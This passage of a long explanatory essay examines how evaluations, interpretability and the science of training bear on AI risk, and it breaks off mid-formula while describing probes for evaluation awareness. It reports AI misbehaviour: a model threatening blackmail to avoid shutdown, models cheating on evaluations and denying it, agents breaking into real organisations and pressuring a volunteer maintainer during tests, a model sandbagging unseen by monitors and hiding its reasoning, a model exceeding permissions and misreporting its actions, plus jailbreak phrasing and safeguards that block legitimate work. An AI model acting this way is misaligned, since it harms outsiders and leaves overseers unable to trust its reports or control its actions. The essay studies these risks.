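# How scientific understanding of AI systems bears on managing their risks

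## What does understanding an AI system mean, and how could it lower risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that produce text piece by piece after training on an enormous amount of human writing. At least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed. The companies behind these systems can run and test their models but mostly cannot explain why a model gave one answer and not another. Bengio and colleagues list gaps in scientific understanding first among the obstacles to managing AI's risks.

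Some of those risks come from people who misuse a model, for instance to plan a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. Others come from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend. Both matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

People who take AI risks seriously disagree about what to do first. Some favor a research-led stance, which holds that risk falls fastest when people study the technology and act on what they find. Others favor a precautionary stance, which holds that the prospect of serious or irreversible harm justifies restrictions before the evidence is conclusive. Supporters of the research-led stance often make the stronger claim that studying models reduces risk more effectively than public concern does. Public concern here means worry about AI among people who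 do not build it, and the political pressure that follows. Whether the stronger claim is true is an open question.

People disagree much less about whether more understanding would help. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) recorded "broad expert agreement" that improving this understanding should be a priority. Progress since then has been modest by the developers' own account. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

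### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units, called neurons, joined by connections of different strengths. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions or trillions of weights. The text is converted to numbers, and each layer combines the numbers it receives and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next word. The activations change with every input, while the weights stay the same.

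Nobody writes the weights. They begin as more or less random numbers, and a training procedure then adjusts them. In the first stage, pre-training, the procedure shows the network a passage, has it predict the next word, and scores the error with a function that engineers call the loss, L. It then works out, for every weight at once, which small change would reduce the loss, and makes that change:

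θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ is the full list of weights, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises most steeply, and η is the step size. Given "The capital of Texas is", an untrained network spreads probability over the whole vocabulary. Each correction makes "Austin" a little more probable. Pre-training repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

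A second stage, post-training, turns the result into a usable assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards some outputs and penalises others. The scores may come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check. Many recent models also learn at this stage to write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

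No one enters a rule telling a modern AI model that Austin is the capital of Texas, or that it should refuse to help with a weapon. This is the main difference from ordinary software. If a food delivery app lets a customer leave a tip, a programmer wrote that function. Even older AI systems differed from modern models in this way. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, also had numbers inside it, but its engineers had chosen them and, as Yudkowsky points out in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, could have stated what each one meant.

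A company can run a model without being able to explain it, because running it takes only arithmetic, and no one has to know what any of the weights stands for. The term "black box" is misleading in one respect, since every number in the box is open to inspection. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers know the network's structure, data, objective and update rule, and can record every weight and activation at every step. Few sciences have such access to what they study. The obstacle, they write, is complexity rather than opacity, because the parts interact in so many ways that a complete record of them explains very little. A single concept is typically spread across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts, so reading the numbers one at a time doesn't explain what the model is doing.

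### What a model does, how it does it, and why training made it so

Understanding an AI system can mean any of three things, and much of the argument about AI risk comes from people meaning different ones.

The most common kind of understanding is knowledge of what a model does. Researchers get it from evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's behaviour. *The Black Box Myth* (Salvaggio, 2025) describes one that Anthropic ran on its model Claude Opus 4. The testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails in which an engineer planned to shut it down. The emails also implied that the engineer was cheating on his spouse. In 84% of the runs, the model produced text that threatened blackmail. This result firmly establishes how the model behaved in one contrived situation, but it doesn't explain why or show how the same model would behave in an ordinary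 office.

Interpretability is the attempt to find out how a model works by examining its internal computation. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that tries to identify a model's internal parts and how they interact. In late 2024, for example, language models tended to say that 9.11 is a bigger number than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had catalogued which kinds of text most strongly activated each position inside a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. When they asked it the question, some of the strongest activations were related to dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky, who saw the demonstration, calls it the first time he had watched anyone debug a language model's thought directly,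 but adds that the same repair in a five-line conventional program would have been trivial.

Understanding an AI system also includes knowing why training produced a behaviour. This is the subject of the science of training and of generalisation, which is how a model's behaviour carries over from its training examples to new situations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare worked example. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI found that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. It then compared outputs from training and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers that mentioned such creatures higher than answers that didn't. Developers had applied that reward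 only in the Nerdy setting, but the behaviour spread to the rest of the model's output, partly because model-written text with many mentions of goblins was included in later training data.

Researchers can have any of these kinds of knowledge without the others. OpenAI explained the goblins from rewards and word counts, without examining the model's internals. Transluce found what was pushing the model towards 9.11 but learned nothing about why training had tied decimals to Bible verses. Simon and colleagues compare interpretability to biology and the theory of training, which they call "learning mechanics", to physics. They regard interpretability as still largely qualitative, while their own field makes numerical predictions but offers little insight into meaning. One success of learning mechanics is a way to scale a network's settings so that engineers can find a good step size η on small,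 cheap networks and reuse it on very large ones. This saves money but has no direct bearing on whether the large network will threaten an engineer.

### Amodei's case for interpretability

Amodei's April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, makes a well-developed case for the research-led stance. The argument relies on several premises, some stronger than others.

Amodei's argument begins with the claim that nobody can stop AI progress, but people can influence the order in which things get built: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He has since moved away from this view, and by September 2026 he was calling for a slower pace, partly to give interpretability time to catch up. The rest of the argument holds without this premise, but its conclusion changes because faster research is no longer the only option.

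Developers do not understand the AI systems they create, which Amodei considers "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He claims that many of AI's risks result from this ignorance. Because developers cannot see a model's mechanisms, they cannot predict misaligned behaviour or rule it out. They also cannot list in advance the tricks, known as jailbreaks, that get a model to reveal dangerous information, so they have to discover each one by trying. Banks and operators of safety-critical equipment hold back from using AI because they cannot put limits on the errors a model might make. This argument is persuasive for misalignment but only half right for misuse. Opacity does not make anyone want a weapon, though it does leave developers unsure whether their safeguards will stop someone who wants one.

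Amodei argues that if a model might deceive its examiners, more testing won't settle whether it is safe, because its outward behaviour is poor evidence. He compares relying on that behaviour to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, which reveals something but not enough. Examining the model's internals would provide an independent check. To keep that check independent, he says developers should be very hesitant to train a production model on what interpretability tools report, because training could teach the model to pass the tools' checks without fixing the underlying problem.

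The optimism rests on the premise that the research has begun to work. Anthropic found over 30 million features, which are patterns of activations that correspond to recognisable concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Researchers also traced some of the steps by which features combine, for example how "Dallas" leads to "Texas" and then to "Austin". In one exercise, a "red team" planted a fault in a model and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong. Multiple blue teams succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

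Amodei himself thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most three per cent of them. The planted-fault exercise was easier than the real task in that the blue teams knew there was something to find.

In "The Urgency of Interpretability", Amodei would bet on interpretability becoming a reliable diagnostic, an "MRI for AI", within five to ten years. He also thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He considers the work urgent because such AI could arrive before the diagnostic is ready. He asks for more researchers, for rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and for controls on chip exports to China, which might give democratic countries an extra year or two. Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

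It is hard to say how close Anthropic is to its 2027 target of reliably detecting "most model problems", because nobody knows how many problems there are. Researchers can plant faults in a model and measure how many are detected, but the resulting rate covers only the kinds of faults people think to plant. The best public evidence of progress is the 19 October 2026 update to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company reports there that all its recent system cards, the documents that describe how it tested each model, include interpretability evidence. It does not list the 2027 target among its current goals, and it retires a broader alignment goal. When Anthropic set that broader goal, it had only "moderate confidence" in the interpretability part and warned that applying the techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release. Anthropic now uses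 interpretability regularly, which is progress since 2025, but it is still a long way from reliable detection.

### From a finding to a lower risk

Amodei himself asks what good it would do for researchers to know every concept and mechanism in a model ("So what?"). Such knowledge makes people safer only if someone uses it.

The simplest way that understanding an AI system can lower risk is by revealing a fault. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies tested new models before release, could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. That decision was based partly on what the companies did not know. Better tests might have shown whether the safeguards were necessary.

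Tracing a fault to its cause matters because the same symptom can need different remedies depending on what produced it. OpenAI's goblins might have reflected a fashion in internet writing, and changing the reward would then have achieved nothing. The company rejected that explanation because a fashion should have shown up evenly among its users, and the goblins showed up unevenly.

Understanding a fault does not guarantee a repair, though people tend to assume one will follow. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI then added an instruction to keep creatures out to the text that its coding tool Codex feeds the model, which it could have done without knowing the cause. Yudkowsky argues more generally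 that being able to read what goes on in a model does not give anyone the power to rearrange it.

Predicting where a model's safeguards will fail would be more useful than fixing any single failure. Researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A developer can block that phrasing, but then somebody finds another. If the developer knew why the training worked on some wordings and not others, it could block the whole family of related phrasings, which Amodei hopes interpretability will eventually make possible for jailbreaks. Existing theory is far from making such predictions. According to Simon and colleagues, it mainly predicts coarse averages, such as how a model's overall performance changes with scale.

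Knowledge about an AI system can also justify releasing it. In other safety-critical industries, a product often has to meet a numerical standard of reliability. Its maker can also present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bengio and colleagues say computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Anthropic's roadmap describes the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its current models in words, as "very low (though not negligible)", whereas an engineer in an older field would be expected to give a failure rate.

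Knowledge of AI systems can also settle arguments among experts. In 2025, Amodei wrote that the case for deceptive or power-seeking AI rested on theory that some people found compelling and others found laughable, and he sympathised with both. He expected interpretability to be the most likely source of any "smoking gun" evidence. But one of the two developments that later changed his mind about the pace of AI development was observed behaviour rather than an interpretability finding. In July 2026, as La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* recounts, around 700 of OpenAI's AI agents joined an attack on the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test.

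Through any of these routes, a finding lowers risk only if it is true, reaches someone with authority, and changes what that person does.

It matters whether an explanation of an AI system is true. Interpretability methods rest on large simplifying assumptions and can mislead when researchers use them badly. False claims about the science can also spread further than correct ones. Yudkowsky reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Neel Nanda, who runs mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. A partner at the firm eventually admitted that it was false. As far as Yudkowsky knows, nobody corrected the record with either government.

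Scientific findings about an AI system may not reach the people who could use them to lower risk. Bengio and colleagues argue that even if researchers closed every scientific gap, governments would still lack what developers know about their training data, their internal tests and the problems they encountered. Even people who receive a finding may not act on it. A company that delays a release to investigate a fault can lose customers to a less careful rival, while any harm from the fault would fall largely on other people.

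### How strong a claim?

"Understanding reduces risk" can mean that understanding is enough for safety, that it is necessary for safety, or that time or money spent on it reduces risk more than the same amount spent on raising public concern.

The claim that understanding AI systems is enough to manage their risks is the easiest to reject, and even interpretability's enthusiasts reject it. Amodei says in a footnote that he does not regard interpretability as the only tool. Yudkowsky, who once urged a foundation to spend a billion dollars on the field, says that understanding what AIs are thinking is "not a full solution" to the problem of pointing them in an intended direction. And however well a developer understands an openly released model, anyone who downloads it can strip out its safeguards.

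Whether understanding is necessary depends on the goal. A developer or government can reduce risk without knowing anything about how a model works, by preventing its release or restricting who may use it. But no one can have good grounds for thinking a very capable model is safe to use throughout an economy without some understanding of how it works. The claim that understanding is necessary is plausible in that sense, although it leaves open how much understanding, or which of the three kinds, would be enough.

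The contested comparison is between research and public concern. One argument for research is that the field is small, so an additional researcher may make a large difference. Yudkowsky guesses that as of early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people as work on making AI more capable, and 0.01% as much funding. Another argument is that a repair applies to every copy of the model and keeps working after press coverage fades.

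The other side can point out that research has the least influence when pressure is strongest, which is when a finding has to change a decision. If competition gives companies little incentive to act on bad news, someone outside has to supply a stronger one. Research can also add to the danger, because knowledge that makes models safer may also bring more capable models sooner. Simon and colleagues list faster training and better performance for the same budget among the benefits of a theory of learning, and Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage.

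Neither case settles the matter, partly because scientific evidence and political concern reinforce each other. Governments at a 2023 summit on AI safety asked for the *International AI Safety Report*. Their concern led to the collection of evidence, which then went back to politicians. Any division of credit between the two for a later decision would be largely arbitrary. It is more sensible to ask where further effort would do more, and the answer may differ from one risk to another.

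### Is the black box a myth?

Some critics think the discussion exaggerates how little people understand AI. Salvaggio, a fellow at the publication Tech Policy Press, argues that people do know how language models work: they associate words in a vast mathematical space and produce text that fits the prompt. He says it is still unclear how particular associations arose from the training data. He notes that the testers in the blackmail test wrote a scenario that left the model two options, blackmail or shutdown, and the model continued the story. In his view, describing this as the mysterious inner life of a machine makes the product sound more impressive than it is, and draws attention away from people already affected by automated systems and towards hypothetical disasters.

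His sharper complaint is that companies can use the mystery around AI systems as an excuse for withholding information. "Interpretability is not transparency," he writes. People at a company decided what hidden instructions to give its model, what data to use and how to judge that data. The company could publish those decisions without any scientific breakthrough.

The reply to the first part is that Salvaggio's description is correct but at the wrong level of detail. Yudkowsky compares it to explaining a car's differential, the mechanism that lets two wheels on an axle turn at different speeds, by talking about quantum fields. The explanation would be true, but the listener still wouldn't know what the gears do. Similarly, "It produces text that fits the prompt" is equally true of the 84% of runs with blackmail and the 16% without, so it does not help anyone predict which will come next.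 Learning that the cause was statistical would also do little to reassure an engineer whose AI assistant had sent a real threat. Salvaggio does not really deny this. He grants that Amodei speaks accurately about the network's internal connections, and calls interpretability "a real and fascinating area of research".

His complaint about excuses is valid, and Bengio and colleagues support it by treating undisclosed information as a separate obstacle from missing science. Exaggerated claims of knowledge can also serve as an excuse. Andreessen Horowitz told governments that AI models were no longer black boxes in order to answer people who wanted safety guidelines. The goblin case involved both secrecy and ignorance. Outsiders could not have found the cause because they had no access to OpenAI's reward signals, and OpenAI, which had designed those signals, still took months to work out their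 effect.

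## What can tests of behaviour tell us, and what have they changed?

Most of what companies and governments know about the dangers of frontier models comes from evaluations. Evaluators can't test whether a model would break into a real hospital network by letting it try, so they give it a smaller, artificial task and infer the danger from its score. That inference has several steps, and a mistake in any of them can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

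### From a feared attack to a verdict

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, often before their release. One harm it studies is a model breaking into an organisation's network without human guidance. The usual test of hacking skill is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to find a hidden string of characters. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each challenge tests one skill in isolation, while a real intrusion takes dozens of linked steps across many machines.

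AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network, or cyber range, called The Last Ones. The model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

A language model only produces text, so evaluators connect it to a program that can run commands and that supplies standard security-testing software. The model writes a command, the program runs it on the simulated network, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. This continues until the model succeeds or reaches its limit, which for The Last Ones can be as much as 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators group the 32 steps into nine milestones, so that a model gets credit for its progress even if it never reaches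 the database.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's later tests, in which a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

With only ten attempts each, these rates are rough. If the attempts were independent, three successes in ten would be compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. These results alone therefore don't show that one model is twice as good as the other. For some purposes, though, the exact rate hardly matters, because a single completed attack shows that the model can do it, and an attacker can try more than once.

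Failures are much weaker evidence. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. On The Last Ones, scores were still rising when the models reached the 100-million-token limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced more successes.

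The last stage is to draw a conclusion from the score. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because The Last Ones has no defenders and does not penalise the model for setting off security alerts.

That limit matters when a company has set a threshold in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. A model could finish The Last Ones every time without meeting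 either condition.

### A trial with people

A cyber range measures what a model can do alone. For biological weapons, the more common worry is what a person could do with a model's help. By 2025 models were outperforming experts on written tests of biology, but finding out whether they would help a beginner at a laboratory bench required an experiment on beginners.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public experiment of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety filters were off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt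 five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The people judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing the chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

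This result does not prove that the models made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work turned out to be much harder. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Some of the other results favoured AI. In growing cells, the core task with the highest success rate, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

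The records of how people worked are as informative as the success rates. Models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. An evaluator who saw only the written tests would have expected a much larger effect.

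But the trial is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", because both the models and people's skill in using them are changing. They published in February 2026, six months after the last session and two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A trial with people gives more realistic evidence than a simulation, but it takes so long that developers have usually replaced the models by the time the results appear.

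### How a score can mislead

AISI has tried to measure the speed of that change. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its shorter cybersecurity tasks, then works out a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds with a chosen probability. In AISI's set-up, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models over time:

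H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then in months, and d is the time the horizon takes to double, also in months. In November 2025 AISI estimated that d was 8 months, which implies that the horizon grows almost threefold in a year. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth in a year. The research non-profit METR measures horizons for software engineering in a similar way, and AISI calculates from METR's results that those horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

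Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends, but AISI could not say by how much. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens. To find a model's horizon, an evaluator needs tasks that are long enough for the model to start failing. AISI keeps the token limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit also makes the models comparable, but it understates what all of them can do.

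Cheating also distorts scores. AISI counts a model as cheating when it takes a shortcut to the goal by breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope, for instance by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the computer that runs the test. AISI does not assume that the model means to deceive anyone. Using an automated monitor to read the records of its cyber evaluations, AISI found that every model it checked had tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often. The true rates may be higher because the monitor can miss cases.

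Suppose a model solves 50 tasks out of 100 honestly and another 12 by cheating. Its score is 62% if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as successes, 50% if it counts them as failures, and 57% if it discards them. None of these is obviously correct, because nobody knows how many of the 12 the model could have solved honestly. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, as one that cheating significantly affected.

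When AISI asked models whether they had cheated, they did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI has people check the records before it publishes a score, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated to get any result it has reported. Those checks take time, which evaluators may not have when a company is about to release a model.

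Sometimes a model fails because the test is faulty. AISI once set a model a task that a mistake in the set-up had made impossible. Judged by its score alone, the model would have seemed to lack skill. But it was so persistent that it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. It could have succeeded if AISI had built the system less securely. A faulty task can therefore lead a model to try illegitimate methods, because no legitimate one will work, as well as produce a misleading score.

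Evaluation awareness is harder to correct for. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, or worse if it treats the test as a game in which nobody can get hurt. Evaluators try to hide the signs of a test, but this is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

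That experiment shows that an agent can work out where it is, but not how much this knowledge changes its behaviour, which is what an evaluator needs to know. Behaviour alone often cannot show this, so researchers also look for signs of evaluation awareness in a model's internal activations.

OpenAI found a related weakness in its model GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that when researchers told Astra to do worse than it could on an evaluation, it did so without the company's monitors noticing. Astra was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from experiments in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They are evidence that Astra can hide its abilities, but give little indication of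 whether it would do so without being asked.

### When tests reached real systems

In 2026, several evaluations led to break-ins at real organisations. Before then, the main worry about a bad evaluation was that its results would be wrong.

In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* lists the break-ins that other developers then disclosed. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. In August Meta said that one of its Muse models had broken into another company, after a set-up mistake in a test by the security firm Irregular gave the model internet access. Google acknowledged in September,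 and only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May.

AISI, whose job is to find such dangers before they reach the public, also had an incident. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI had been running a cyber range 122 times with seven models, with internet access and without the developers' filters, to see the most the models could do. In 10 of those runs, an agent had acted against real people or organisations without permission. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and has found no evidence of real-world harm, although it says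 several cases came close to causing harm.

Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model, and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35. These numbers are a poor guide to how often each model misbehaves, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that it had left behind. Several of AISI's choices also made trouble more likely. Some of the instructions were faulty and led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within its limits. AISI had also not forbidden the agents to use the internet against outsiders, because earlier models had not seemed to need such a rule. But the agent sometimes went out of bounds even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

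AISI also does not know when the agent understood that its targets were real, and the evidence from its analysis so far is mixed. If the agent thought everything was part of the exercise, evaluation awareness contributed to the danger, and the usual advice to make tests more realistic would not be enough to prevent another incident. AISI has decided to stop relying on the agent's judgement. It now requires a specific justification for any internet access and is restricting what agents can reach. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

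The break-ins also changed how companies train models. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems, and held back some larger training runs for longer. Despite these measures, on 20 September a research model that was supposed to be working offline reached a public chatbot during training. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added further precautions.

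These incidents are awkward for both sides of the argument about research and public concern. The evaluations exposed behaviour that many people had regarded as hypothetical, but did so by putting outsiders at risk without their consent.

### What companies did with the results

OpenAI's handling of Astra was probably the shortest path from a test result to a decision in 2026. After several days of internal evaluations, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it said that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

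OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. This last test comes much closer to what the Critical threshold describes than a test on an undefended range does.

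OpenAI released Astra even though it had reached the Critical threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development and before release, and OpenAI judged that Astra had them. It delayed parts of the model's development, trained it to refuse more requests and at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests with hacking-related jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards may also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

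The evidence is less clear on how well Astra stays within its limits when nobody is trying to misuse it. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and OpenAI called it "our most aligned model to date". But on 28 September, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

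Both results may be correct. OpenAI's tests focus largely on whether a model respects explicit restrictions, and a model can improve at that while still going too far where nobody has written a rule. Astra may also have recognised one kind of test more easily than the other. Either way, a score of zero in one company's test was not enough to show that the behaviour had gone. On 22 September, almost three weeks after the launch, OpenAI (2026) added a note to Astra's system card saying that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and published new results for them.

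OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the plan after internal testing. The model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking first, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The cause seems to have been partly a trade-off. According to Mint, the new model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to choose between that persistence and keeping the model within its authorised limits.

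OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public example of a test result stopping a release, and it went against the company's commercial interest. Outsiders can check very little of the basis for it. The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report did not identify them. OpenAI also set the standard and judged for itself that the model had not met it. The decision followed a summer of break-ins, political attention and calls for a slowdown, so nobody can say whether the same scores would have stopped a release a year earlier.

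On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model in January instead of November. It would also delay the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reached a higher standard, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the training delay a proactive step and said that no security or safety risk had prompted it. Anthropic was responding to how fast the technology was moving, not to a particular model failing a particular test. It planned to use the six weeks to move technical staff into security and alignment work and to build computing systems that would make its models harder to steal.

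## What has looking inside models revealed?

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it called the model its "most aligned" yet. But the model often said during tests that it thought it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that this recognition partly explained the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025). More tests of the same kind would not have settled the matter, because the model might have recognised those too. Researchers needed a way to change whether the model recognised a test and see if its behaviour changed too.

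### Probes and steering

For every token it processes, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each layer. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space, so that the further the point lies along a direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

A probe is a simple classifier that looks for one of these directions. To build a probe for evaluation awareness, researchers collect activations from tests and from ordinary conversations, and label each example. They then choose a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that

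p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

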